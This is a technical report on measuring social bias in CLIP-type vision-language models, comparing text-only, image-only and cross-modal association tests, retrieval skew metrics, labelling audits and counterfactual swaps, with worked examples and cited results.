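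There is less evidence on social groups. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that CLIP's text vectors for occupations carry a gender bias, in line with earlier findings on word vectors. On the SEAT test comparing European American and African American names, BERT scored 0.05 and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, scored 0.19. Neither score was significant, but *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found a significant race effect in CLIP's text encoder. This difference seems to come from training on captions rather than on text alone, but the geometry problem could also explain it.

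A more direct approach is to replace CLIP's text encoder with one that learned from text alone. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, audited multilingual models built this way and concluded that they were more biased than English CLIP. However, their scores compare images with texts, so they do not isolate the text encoder. Their figures are also inconsistent, since the text gives 2.58 as one model's gender-crime score but the detailed results list the same number under race and crime. It is still unclear whether CLIP's text encoder has stronger social associations than a comparable language model.

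### Rare names, default groups and templates

A name that appears only a few times in an encoder's training data may get an unreliable vector. Ghate and colleagues suspect that this distorted their age scores. Across their models, text tests placed young people closer to pleasantness, while image tests placed old people closer. They point out that text tests often represent old people by old-fashioned names, which are less frequent. They did not test this explanation, and photos of old people may convey something different from names.

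An auditor can check whether name frequency affects an age-bias score by plotting each name's association against how often the name appears in a large public caption set. If the rare names account for the score, it reflects frequency as much as age. Conceptual 12M, a public set of 12 million image-caption pairs, replaces people's names with a generic person marker. A text encoder trained only on that set has seen very few names, so a score near zero on a names test is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

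Group labels avoid rare names but have a problem that linguists call markedness. *Marked Personas* (2023) explains that writers tend to leave dominant groups unlabelled, so texts from the United States often mention race only for people who are not white. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that the people who wrote captions for Flickr30K, a set of Flickr photos, used "black" and "asian" much more often than "white" or "caucasian". An encoder trained on such captions can learn that "woman" without an adjective usually means a white woman.

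CLIP's scores show signs of this default. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared photos of faces with the prompts "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". For white faces, CLIP preferred the prompt without a race in 51, 54 and 33 percent of cases in three image sets. In two of the sets, the rate was significantly lower for other groups. Since the rate for white faces was only 33 percent in one set, the default is a tendency that depends on the images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises another study by Wolfe and Caliskan, in which CLIP was more likely to apply "person" to white and male faces.

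If a text encoder treats "woman" as white by default, a test of "woman" against "man" may mostly measure attitudes to white women. May and colleagues compared names typical of Black women with names typical of white women, using attributes from the stereotype of the angry Black woman, such as "loud" and "hostile" against "quiet" and "friendly". Two sentence encoders, InferSent and GenSen, had scores of 0.98 and 1.05, both significant. A test of women against men would miss this bias because it is a difference between two groups of women. To check for a default in CLIP, an auditor can encode "a photo of a woman", "a photo of a white woman" and "a photo of a Black woman" and see which of the last two is closer to the first.

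Templates cause trouble because no sentence is completely neutral to an encoder. May and colleagues' results show how far the score can move when the same words appear alone and in bland sentences:

| Test | Encoder | Words alone | In neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | averaged GloVe vectors | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | averaged GloVe vectors | 1.41 | 0.52 |
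| Male and female names, career and family | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Male and female names, competence | BERT | −0.81 | 0.39 |

When the sentence describes the person as an engineer, BERT's competence score rises further, to 1.17. The three ways of presenting the same names give a large negative score, a moderate positive one and a large positive one, and only the last is significant. Tests of whether men are associated with mathematics and with science should give similar results, but BERT's p-values on the sentence versions were 0.00001 for one and 0.14 for the other. May and colleagues conclude that SEAT's results may not generalise beyond the sentences tested.

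Templates also inflate significance. With SEAT, sentence tests tended to give smaller effect sizes than word tests but more significant results, probably because SEAT puts each name into eight sentences. Eight names per group become 64 items, but items that share a name are not independent. It is safer to average the eight vectors for each name and run the test on the averages, which leaves eight items per group. As with word lists, the auditor can also report the range of $d$ across templates.

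## Measuring bias in the image encoder alone

An image encoder takes only images as input, so a bias test must represent both the social groups and the concepts with pictures. Steed and Caliskan's Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) uses photographs of people as the targets and photographs that stand for a concept as the attributes. The formulas for $d$ and the p-value are the same as in the word test.

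For a CLIP-type image encoder, the procedure is:

1. Choose two sets of photographs of people, such as 40 of men and 40 of women.
2. Choose two sets of attribute photographs, such as 21 for "career" and 21 for "family".
3. Resize and crop every picture as the model requires, and check that the crop has not cut off a face.
4. Encode each picture and multiply its vector by the projection matrix $W_i$.
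5. Compute the association of each photograph of a person with the attributes, then $d$ and the p-value.

Steed and Caliskan's public repository, *Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)*, contains their images and a function that runs the test. Janghorbani and de Melo counted only about 600 images in the collection, with about 500 concerning gender and race and fewer than 20 for each of the other groups.

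### Turning a concept into pictures

The second step is the weakest. When Steed and Caliskan searched Google Images for "pleasantness", they got mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself. So they searched instead for concrete words, such as "rainbow" and "morgue", that people had already rated for pleasantness and for how easily they bring an image to mind. This gave them 55 pleasant and 55 unpleasant pictures. For "career" they used words such as "office" and "business".

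People rated only the words, though, not the pictures. A picture also shows much more than the word it was chosen to represent. For example, "wedding" is one of the pleasant words, and if the wedding photographs show mostly white couples, a test of race against pleasantness will partly measure the couples' race. Steed and Caliskan reduced this problem by using family pictures only if they showed equal numbers of men and women, and by preferring plain backgrounds for single objects and people. They note that a positive result still shows an association between these particular sets of pictures, and that it extends to the concepts only if the pictures represent them well.

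The Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS) removes part of the problem, because people rated the valence of each of its 900 photographs directly. Ghate and colleagues took their attribute pictures from it for the 131-model study. But OASIS includes photographs of people, which an auditor should balance or remove, and its valence ratings don't help with "career" or "science". Office pictures share desks, screens and indoor light, so a photograph of a man may be close to them only because it was taken indoors. As with word lists, the auditor can leave out the pictures for one search word at a time and recompute $d$, to check whether a pleasantness score depends on, for example, the wedding pictures.

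### Choosing the photographs of people

Three public datasets are common sources of target photographs. Each makes a tradeoff between control and variety, and they differ in who decided which group a person belongs to.

| Set | Contents | Source of the labels | Useful for | Main confound or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database (CFD) | 597 controlled portraits of Asian, Black, Latino and White men and women | The people photographed | Comparing groups in the same setting | Few people per group, no everyday context |
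| FairFace | Varied face photographs, balanced over seven race groups, two genders and nine age groups | Annotators, from appearance | Covering more groups, training classifiers | Uneven image quality, annotators' assumptions |
| FACET | Everyday photographs of people, many with an occupation such as dancer | Annotators, from appearance | Comparing men and women in the same occupation | Objects and backgrounds that differ by gender |
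| OASIS (attributes only) | 900 photographs of animals, people, objects and scenes | Raters, who scored valence | Pleasant and unpleasant attribute sets | Some pictures include people |

In their propagation study, Ghate and colleagues chose CFD over FairFace because FairFace has no self-identified labels and its noisier pictures could bias the annotators. If annotators judge race partly from hair or clothing, a model that responds to those cues will seem to respond to race. Annotators' labels are still adequate for studying how a model treats people who look a certain way, since the model also has only their appearance to go on, but they don't support claims about how it treats people who identify a certain way.

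CFD is small, with 597 portraits across eight combinations of race and gender, or about 75 people for each. Ghate and colleagues enlarged it by blending portraits of people from the same group into new faces, called morphs, and used 1,000 images for each of six groups. Morphing averages out individual peculiarities such as an unusual hairstyle, but it adds no new people, so the p-value should come from the original portraits. The morphs can be used to check that $d$ is stable.

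### What else differs between the photographs

If a test's photographs of women mostly show kitchens and those of men mostly show workshops, an encoder that ignored gender would still place the photographs of men closer to pictures of work. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured such differences by removing everything from each photograph except one kind of information, then training classifiers to guess the person's gender from what was left. On gender-balanced FACET photographs, where random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, the classifiers reached 70.6 percent from a list of the detected objects, 62.1 from the background with the person blacked out, 57.0 from an 8-by-8-pixel version that kept only rough colours, and 49.9 from lighting alone.

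They then tested whether these differences affect bias scores. They retrieved images for neutral prompts such as "A photo of a doctor" and computed MaxSkew, the largest over-representation of either gender among the top 1,000 results, on a logarithmic scale. Blacking out 10 percent of the objects changed one CLIP model's score by 21.9 percent on FACET and by 16.6 percent on average over four datasets. A SigLIP model's score on FACET changed by only 6.7 percent. These scores are cross-modal, but an image-only test uses the same vectors for the photographs, so the problem applies there too.

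Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks measure responses to such features rather than gender bias. That goes too far for some purposes. If an image search ranks women lower for "doctor" because they appear with fewer medical instruments, users still see fewer women. The context matters most when measuring what the encoder associates with the people themselves. Hirota and colleagues also warn that removing every feature related to gender can remove informative ones, and they recommend reporting each bias score along with how much it changes under small edits. An auditor can do the same with iEAT by blurring backgrounds and recomputing $d$.

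Clothing and pose need the same attention as backgrounds. A picture of anyone in a suit will resemble office pictures, and close-ups of one group will differ from full-length pictures of another partly because of the framing. Image resolution can also matter. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* reports young-old scores for three versions of BEiT, an image-only model, fine-tuned at different input resolutions. The score was 1.59 at 224 pixels, 0.45 at 384 and 0.01 at 512, although fine-tuning may account for some of the change.

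Brightness is a particular problem in tests of skin tone. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, point out that the pleasant pictures in iEAT are brighter than the unpleasant ones, just as photographs of light skin are brighter than those of dark skin. They found 13 apparent social biases in a network with random weights. When they shuffled the pixels of the target pictures, destroying every shape and keeping only the distribution of pixel values, 11 of the 13 remained. A trained model's score on such a test is therefore evidence of prejudice only if it clearly differs from the scores of several random networks on the same pictures.

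Controlled portraits remove most differences in setting. Generated counterfactual pairs go further, because an image generator draws the same scene twice and changes only the person's race or gender. Within each pair, the auditor can subtract one image's association score from the other's, and replace the usual permutation test with one that randomly swaps the two group labels inside pairs. But the generator has its own biases. If it gives every Black woman short hair, the pair differs in hair as well as race.

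The measured bias can depend heavily on whether the test pictures are generated or real. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (*When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, 2026) tested SteerViT, which adds text-controlled layers to the image encoder DINOv2 so that a prompt makes it highlight the matching part of a picture. They showed it grids of four women of different races with the prompt "the man". On generated pictures, SteerViT selected the Black woman 75.6 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. After they controlled for hair length, background brightness and a masculinity score from CLIP, the odds ratio for the Black woman was 7.6 on the generated pictures but 2.0 on real FairFace faces. Either the generated women differed in some further way, or the variety in the real photographs hid part of the effect. An audit that uses generated pairs should therefore repeat the test on real photographs.

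### Biases that appear without captions

Image encoders that never saw a caption show which biases can come from pictures alone. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* ran iEAT on six of them. DINO, MoCo and MSN learn to give similar vectors to different views of one picture. BEiT and MAE learn to fill in masked parts, and iGPT predicts the next pixel. SigLIP 2's image-only losses belong to the same two families. A positive score means that the first group is closer to the first attribute:

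| Test | DINO | MoCo | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, career and family | 0.38 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Men and women, science and liberal arts | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.31 | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Other people and Arab-Muslims, pleasantness | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Thin and overweight people, pleasantness | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
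| European and Native Americans, pleasantness | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −1.32 | −1.15 |
| Light and dark skin, pleasantness | −0.13 | −0.11 | −1.09 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | −0.12 | 1.68 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

All six models place men closer to career pictures, Arab-Muslims closer to unpleasant ones and thin people closer to pleasant ones. This agreement is limited evidence because all six were tested on the same photographs, and a confound in the photographs would affect every model. The Arab-Muslim and weight tests use only ten pictures per group, and both image-only studies link early-layer scores on the weight test to brightness. The career test uses 40 per group and is the best supported of the three.

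The flower-insect row is a check on the valence tests, but four of the six models place insects closer than flowers to the pleasant pictures. The most likely explanation is that the vectors of the "pleasant" pictures don't represent pleasantness in these models. If so, the scores for social groups on the same pictures are hard to interpret. An auditor should run this check first.

The study concludes that the training objective can reverse a bias even when the training data stay the same. As an example, it describes MoCo and MAE as having opposite associations for Native Americans, but its reported scores for both are negative. The scores for DINO and MAE do have opposite signs.

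It is unclear which training objective produces the most bias. Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 iEAT tests on each of 11 image-only models with the same older architecture. At a threshold of 0.01, contrastive models showed 8 to 12 biases, while a model trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated showed none. In the vision transformer study, by contrast, the three view-matching models showed fewer biases than the three that reconstruct pictures. Neither comparison includes CLIP's loss, which contrasts pictures with captions rather than with other pictures.

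Steed and Caliskan also found the same associations in images generated by iGPT. They cropped ten artificial portraits below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. Suits or other career clothing appeared in 42.5 percent of the completions for male faces, while 52.5 percent of those for female faces showed a bikini or a low-cut top.

Encoders may become biased by learning which objects appear near men and which near women. To test this explanation, the vision transformer study used an image generator to swap men and women in 159,393 ImageNet pictures, then trained models from scratch with and without the extra pictures. With them, the career score fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in MoCo but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 in MAE. The swapped pictures made the training set only about 12 percent larger, so these results are weak evidence against the explanation.

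*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found a significant career bias in CLIP's image vectors, whereas the science bias mentioned earlier was significant only in its text vectors. The image encoder thus shows the same pattern as the caption-free models, which suggests that its gender associations come largely from the pictures. If so, the two encoders can acquire different biases from the same image-caption pairs.

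### Encoding an attribute is not the same as associating it

An encoder can represent gender without linking it to any stereotype, and a good encoder has to represent it for users to search for "a photo of a woman". The standard way to measure whether an encoder represents an attribute such as gender is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The auditor trains the probe on labelled faces, tests it on different people and compares its accuracy with guessing. The usual dataset is FairFace, because it is large and balanced. Running the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much of the accuracy comes from simple cues such as brightness.

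The relation between the probe and iEAT follows from the formula for $d$. Let $\delta$ be the average unit vector of group $X$ minus that of group $Y$, and let $v$ be the difference vector for the attributes. The numerator of $d$ is then

$$m_X-m_Y=\delta\cdot v$$

A probe can use any direction in which the groups differ, but the gap in association between the groups depends only on the part of $\delta$ that lies along $v$. Suppose that all photographs of women have the vector (0.50, 0.50, 0.71), all those of men have (0.50, −0.50, 0.71), and the career-minus-family vector is (0.20, 0, 0). A probe can identify gender perfectly from the second coordinate, but every photograph has an association of 0.10 with career, so the gap is zero. If the men's first coordinate were 0.60, their association would be 0.12 and the gap 0.02, but the probe's accuracy would stay the same.

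A large $d$ on many photographs means that a linear probe on the same unit vectors should also succeed, because sorting people by their association with career is itself a linear classifier. But a successful probe does not imply a large $d$ for any particular stereotype. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* includes plots in which a male and a female dancer from FACET lie far apart. These don't imply a large $d$ either, because the photographs also show different people in different places.

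Azizi and colleagues' results show the distinction in DINOv2. A linear probe on the encoder's vectors, which involve no text, recovered perceived gender with an accuracy of 0.90 and perceived race with 0.61, where guessing among seven groups would give about 0.14. But with the text-controlled layers switched off, the model's attention did not favour men, and in grids of two women and two men it selected a woman about 55 percent of the time. With the layers on and the prompt "the person", it selected a woman only 15.4 percent of the time. The probe's accuracy was only slightly higher with the layers on and the prompt "the face", at 0.94 for gender and 0.64 for race.

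This shows that a stereotype can appear or disappear while the probe's accuracy stays almost constant. It does not show that DINOv2 is free of stereotypes, because attention is a different measure from association between vectors. An audit of carry-over should therefore report both the probe and iEAT, and run the probe on vectors from before and after the projection. If accuracy drops sharply after the projection, the joint space holds less information about the attribute than the image encoder does.

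## Measuring bias in the joint space, and how each encoder enters the score

An image encoder may hold a lot of information about gender or race, but in image search and image labelling that information affects users only through the scores that compare images with texts. Auditors measure bias in these scores by running association tests, counting who appears in search results, checking which labels the model gives to photographs of people, or changing a person's group while holding everything else fixed. In a dual encoder, all of these methods use the same image-text cosines, so each encoder's contribution can be worked out exactly.

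### The two cross-modal association tests

A cross-modal association test takes its groups from one encoder and its attributes from the other. The image-as-target test uses photographs for the groups and words for the attributes, for example photographs of Muslims and Christians with pleasant and unpleasant words. The text-as-target test uses phrases such as "a Muslim person" for the groups and pleasant and unpleasant pictures for the attributes. The formulas for $d$ and the p-value stay the same, and both tests use the projected vectors.

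The image-as-target test is closer to image labelling, where the model starts from a photograph and picks words. The text-as-target test is closer to image search, where a user types the name of a group and the model ranks pictures. The text-as-target test names the group in a phrase, while the image-as-target test relies on visible cues in photographs. Janghorbani and de Melo found their photographs by searching Flickr with 10 to 12 keywords per group, and annotators then removed irrelevant pictures. Some of the remaining pictures may still show a church or a mosque as prominently as a person, in which case the score would partly measure associations with buildings.

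Researchers do not always use the word "target" for the social groups. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022), Berg, Hall and colleagues treat concept words as the targets and photographs of faces as the attributes. This looks like a text-as-target test, but the groups are still photographs and the concepts are still words, so the cosines are those of the image-as-target test. An invented example shows what changes when the two sets trade roles:

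| | "joy" | "peace" | "grief" | "prison" | Photo's association with pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group $X$, photo 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Group $X$, photo 2 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Group $Y$, photo 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Group $Y$, photo 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Word's association with $X$ rather than $Y$ | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.06 | |

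With the photographs as targets, the difference of means is 0.05, $d$ is 1.86 and the p-value is 1/6. With the words as targets, the difference of means is again 0.05, but $d$ falls to 0.97 and the p-value rises to 1/3, because the words vary more than the photographs do. As the bottom row shows, "joy" and "prison" produce the whole effect, while "peace" and "grief" have small effects in the opposite direction. Computing both versions takes almost no extra work, and a score that holds across photographs but not across words may depend on one or two entries in the word list.

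Berg and colleagues found that the association test was unstable in vision-language models. For gender, it gave opposite signs on two sets of face photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and small changes in prompt wording could reverse the sign on either set. They suggest that the test fails on long prompts because Caliskan and colleagues designed it for single words. The sign of $d$ depends only on the difference of means, which is the same whichever set is the target, so their result also applies to the image-as-target test. The instability may also mean that the adjectives they used are only weakly associated with gender, since a score near zero changes sign easily.

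### Counting who appears in search results

Berg and colleagues preferred two measures from research on search rankings, which earlier researchers had applied to LinkedIn's search for job candidates. The auditor gives the model a query that ought to be neutral, such as "a photo of a smart person", ranks a set of labelled photographs by their cosine with it, and looks at the top $k$. If $p_A$ is group $A$'s share of those $k$ photographs and $q_A$ is the share it should have, then

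$$\text{Skew}_A@k=\ln\frac{p_A}{q_A},\qquad \text{MaxSkew}@k=\max_A\,\text{Skew}_A@k$$

Suppose the top ten results show seven men and three women, and the desired share is half each. The skew for men is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and the skew for women is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. MaxSkew is the larger of the two, 0.34, and it would be zero if the shares were equal.

The auditor chooses the desired share $q$. If 60 percent of the collection shows men, a random ranking would also show about 60 percent men, and an auditor who sets $q$ at one half would count that as bias in the model. The score also depends on the number of results, $k$. With two equally common groups and $k=10$, a ranking that ignored gender would have an average MaxSkew of about 0.21, because ten random people seldom divide evenly. With $k=1{,}000$, the average would be about 0.025. Berg and colleagues used $k=1{,}000$ and measured a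 gender MaxSkew of 0.233 on FairFace for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, which corresponds to a top 1,000 in which about 63 percent of the people are of one gender. At $k=10$, the same score would be hard to tell from chance.

The maximum possible MaxSkew also depends on the number of groups. It is ln 2, or 0.69, for two equal groups and ln 7, or 1.95, for seven. Berg and colleagues report that CLIP's racial bias was more than twice its gender bias, based on MaxSkew scores of 0.549 and 0.233. As a share of the maximum, however, the race score is 28 percent and the gender score 34 percent. Comparing MaxSkew between attributes with different numbers of groups therefore means little without this adjustment.

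MaxSkew ignores the order of the top $k$ results. The other measure, normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL), takes order into account. For each position $i$, it compares the group shares in the top $i$ results with the desired shares, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_i=\sum_A p_A\ln(p_A/q_A)$. It then averages these values, giving earlier positions more weight:

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{\sum_i D_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

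If four results show three men and one woman, MaxSkew@4 is 0.41 in any order, while NDKL is 0.60 if the woman comes last and 0.30 if she comes first. NDKL never reaches zero when more than one group should appear, because the first result always shows a single group. Even a list of four that alternates between men and women has an NDKL of 0.28. As with MaxSkew, an auditor can shuffle the collection to find the score of a neutral ranking.

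Berg and colleagues describe both measures as more robust than the association test. This is partly because neither formula can give a negative value, so the scores cannot change sign. The scores also don't show which group the model favours, so the auditor has to report the signed skews as well. They vary with the photographs used, and the CLIP model that scored 0.233 on FairFace scored 0.034 on UTKFace. The two measures can also rank models differently. Among nine models, the one with the lowest NDKL (0.066) had only the fourth-lowest MaxSkew (0.206).

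A simpler measure, Bias@K, is the normalised difference between the numbers of masculine and feminine images in the top $K$, and it keeps the sign of that difference. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used it in 2021 to test CLIP with gender-neutral queries. On a set of 1,000 everyday photographs, about 6.4 of the top ten results showed men. The gender labels came from captions people had written for the photographs, so a habit of mentioning one gender more than the other could affect the count.

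A retrieval audit is easy to extend to many queries. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put 374 words from ten categories of bias into prompts and examined which faces CLIP retrieved for each word. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly faces of Middle Eastern men.

Retrieval measures and association tests can disagree because a ranking uses one text vector, while an association test uses the difference between two. In *Bias Begets Bias*, images of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher on average than images of female ones for the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". An association test with "doctor" and "nurse" as its attributes would combine these into a gap of 0.081. If the men's images had scored 0.02 higher for both words, that gap would have been zero, but men would still have tended to rank higher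 in both searches. Rankings also depend on the highest scores rather than the average, so a group with the same average score as another but a wider spread will tend to fill more of the top results.

### Labelling faces from a list of words

In zero-shot labelling, the model receives a photograph and a list of possible labels, and the label with the highest cosine wins. An audit by OpenAI's researchers in 2021 gave CLIP photographs from FairFace and a list that combined 14 labels for race and gender with four non-human ones, such as "gorilla", and three related to crime, such as "thief". It then counted how often a person received a non-human or criminal label. Berg and colleagues repeated the test, and got very different results for the share of faces with a crime-related label:

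| | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI audit | 16.4% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Berg and colleagues | 3.0% | 26.9% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4 percent of Black faces in the OpenAI audit and 0.2 percent in the repeat by Berg and colleagues. They put each label into the phrase "a photo of a …", and could not tell whether the original audit had used a similar phrase. The two audits may also have used different versions of CLIP. Any report of a misclassification rate should include the model, the full label list and the prompt wording.

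A stereotype does not easily explain the high rate of "criminal" labels for white faces in both audits. The text encoder may be partly responsible. If CLIP treats white as the default and gives the label "white man" a relatively low score for white faces, then "criminal" needs a lower score to be chosen. Because the chosen label depends on the alternatives, a labelling rate can change even when the faces' similarity to "criminal" does not.

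Janghorbani and de Melo used a list of 60 positive and 60 negative words and recorded the 15 closest to each group's photographs. For Muslims, 11 of the 15 were negative, including "terrorist" and "extremist", and for Jewish people 12 were. For Christians and Buddhists, 12 of the 15 were positive. The scores were close together, however. Among the closest words to photographs of Muslims, "impoverished" scored 22.2 and "virtuous" 21.2. "Unjust" and "admirable" also appear in the lists for all five religions. Such lists are useful for finding stereotypes that a general pleasantness score would hide, but identifying the words distinctive to a group requires a comparison between groups, as in an association test.

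### Swapping the group on one side

Photographs of men and women differ in many ways besides gender, so a gap between them may reflect their surroundings. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022), in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, introduced a method called CounterBias that changes only the group. They built it for models that fuse the two modalities, meaning that image and text interact inside the network and the model can fill in a missing word. Given a photograph of a woman shopping and the sentence "the woman is …", the model predicts the missing word. CounterBias then swaps the gender and measures the change in the probability of "shopping":

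$$\text{bias}=\frac{P(\text{shopping}\mid\text{swapped})-P(\text{shopping}\mid\text{original})}{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{swapped})-P(\text{woman}\mid\text{original})}$$

If the swap lowers the probability of "shopping" from 0.50 to 0.42 and the model's probability that the input shows a woman from 0.9 to 0.1, the bias is −0.08/−0.8, or 0.10 toward women. In the text, the swap replaces "woman" with "man". In the image, Zhang and colleagues use the model's gradients to alter the pixels slightly until the model classifies the person as a man. This leaves the background alone, whereas an image generator might change it. However, the person in the altered photograph may not look like a man to a human viewer, and each model receives its own version of the photograph.

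The auditor can swap the image and hold the text fixed, swap the text and hold the image fixed, or swap both. Zhang and colleagues call the one-sided results unimodal biases, but both inputs are present throughout, so in the sense used here they are cross-modal. On 24,000 image-text pairs, the average size of the bias, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Concepts | Image swapped | Text swapped | Both swapped |
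|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | activities | 7.93 | 4.68 | 10.56 |
| ALBEF | occupations | 9.04 | 3.15 | 13.12 |
| ViLT | activities | 10.37 | 2.17 | 10.99 |
| ViLT | occupations | 16.84 | 4.02 | 14.31 |

Swapping the image had the larger effect each time. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because images carry more information than text. The formula may also contribute. It divides by one for a text swap, which counts as a complete change of gender, but it can divide by a smaller number for an image swap, which enlarges the result. For occupations, swapping both the image and the text changed ViLT's prediction less than swapping the image alone, so the two effects can partly offset each other.

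In ALBEF, the image and text biases had the same direction for almost every activity, whereas in ViLT they often had opposite directions. ALBEF trains separate image and text encoders with a contrastive loss like CLIP's before fusing their outputs, and Zhang and colleagues think this contrastive step forces the biases to agree. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrastive training, though, because the models differ in many other ways, including that ViLT has no separate encoders.

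A dual encoder has no missing word to predict, so an auditor has to apply the same idea to the cosines and choose the caption carefully. Suppose a photograph of a woman shopping scores 0.28 with "a woman shopping" and 0.23 with "a man shopping", while a matched photograph of a man scores 0.24 and 0.26. Starting from the woman's photograph and the caption "a woman shopping", swapping only the photograph lowers the score by 0.04, and swapping only the caption lowers it by 0.05. Most of each drop is correct, because the caption no longer fits the picture. The auditor can better measure the image side by keeping a neutral caption, such as "a person shopping", and swapping only the photograph. For the text side, the auditor can take a picture with no people in it, such as the inside of a shop, and compare its scores with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman".

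### Four products behind the four tests

The following derivation is this report's own. It extends the product that linked the probe to the image-only test, in which the numerator of $d$ is the dot product of a group difference vector and an attribute difference vector. A dual encoder yields two group vectors, $g_I$ from photographs and $g_T$ from phrases, and two attribute vectors, $a_I$ from pictures and $a_T$ from words. These combine into four tests:

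| | Attributes as pictures | Attributes as words |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups as photographs** | image-only: $g_I\cdot a_I$ | image-as-target: $g_I\cdot a_T$ |
| **Groups as phrases** | text-as-target: $g_T\cdot a_I$ | text-only: $g_T\cdot a_T$ |

The standard deviation in the denominator is positive, so the product $g_I\cdot a_T$ determines the sign of each score. In a search, the query's text vector $t$ replaces $a_T$, and $g_I\cdot t$ is the difference between the groups' average scores for that query. Swapping images under a neutral caption measures the same quantity, but with matched pairs instead of two separate groups.

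The image-only and image-as-target tests share $g_I$, so any difference between their numerators comes from $a_I$ and $a_T$. Image-only bias reaches the image-as-target test only so far as the two attribute vectors agree along $g_I$. To separate the two effects, write $a_T=c\,a_I+r$, where $c=(a_I\cdot a_T)/\lVert a_I\rVert^2$ and $r$ is the part of $a_T$ at right angles to $a_I$. Then

$$g_I\cdot a_T=c\,(g_I\cdot a_I)+g_I\cdot r$$

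The first term is the image-only bias, rescaled. The other comes from whatever the words express that the pictures do not.

Three small examples show what can happen:

| | $g_I$ | $a_I$ | $a_T$ | Image-only | Image-as-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | (0.2, 0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.05, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Carry-over | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.05, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
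| Cross-modal bias only | (0, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.02 |

In the reversal, the attribute vectors have a cosine of 0.46, so the pictures and words for "pleasant" agree fairly well. With $c = 0.75$, the image-only bias contributes 0.015 to the cross-modal numerator. But the photographs of the two groups also differ on the third coordinate, which is nonzero only in the attribute vector for the words. That coordinate adds −0.02, and a smaller mismatch on the first coordinate adds −0.005, so the numerator is −0.01.

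The carry-over example has the same attribute vectors, so their cosine is still 0.46. The only change is that the groups no longer differ on the third coordinate, and the bias now keeps its sign and half its size. The cosine between $a_I$ and $a_T$ is therefore not enough to predict carry-over, which also depends on which coordinates the groups differ on.

For the last example, let the phrases for the groups have the difference vector $g_T$ = (0.2, 0, 0). The text-only product $g_T\cdot a_T$ and the image-only product are both zero, but both cross-modal products are 0.02. An auditor who tested each encoder alone would find no bias, yet the model would associate photographs of one group with the pleasant words, and phrases for that group with the pleasant pictures.

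The cosine between $a_I$ and $a_T$ must exceed $\sqrt{1-\cos^2(g_I,a_I)}$ to guarantee that a bias keeps its sign. In the reversal example, $g_I$ and $a_I$ have a cosine of 0.63, so the threshold is 0.77. If the groups differ mostly in ways unrelated to pleasantness, and $g_I$ and $a_I$ have a cosine of only 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.95.

This is a worst case, because two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a random mismatch between pictures and words would rarely reverse a sizeable bias. But the mismatch need not be random. The pleasant pictures in a common image-only test are brighter than the unpleasant ones. If the photographs of one group are also brighter, the image-only score includes an artefact that has no counterpart in $a_T$, since words have no brightness. The image-as-target score may then be lower because it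 leaves out this artefact, not because the joint space hides a bias.

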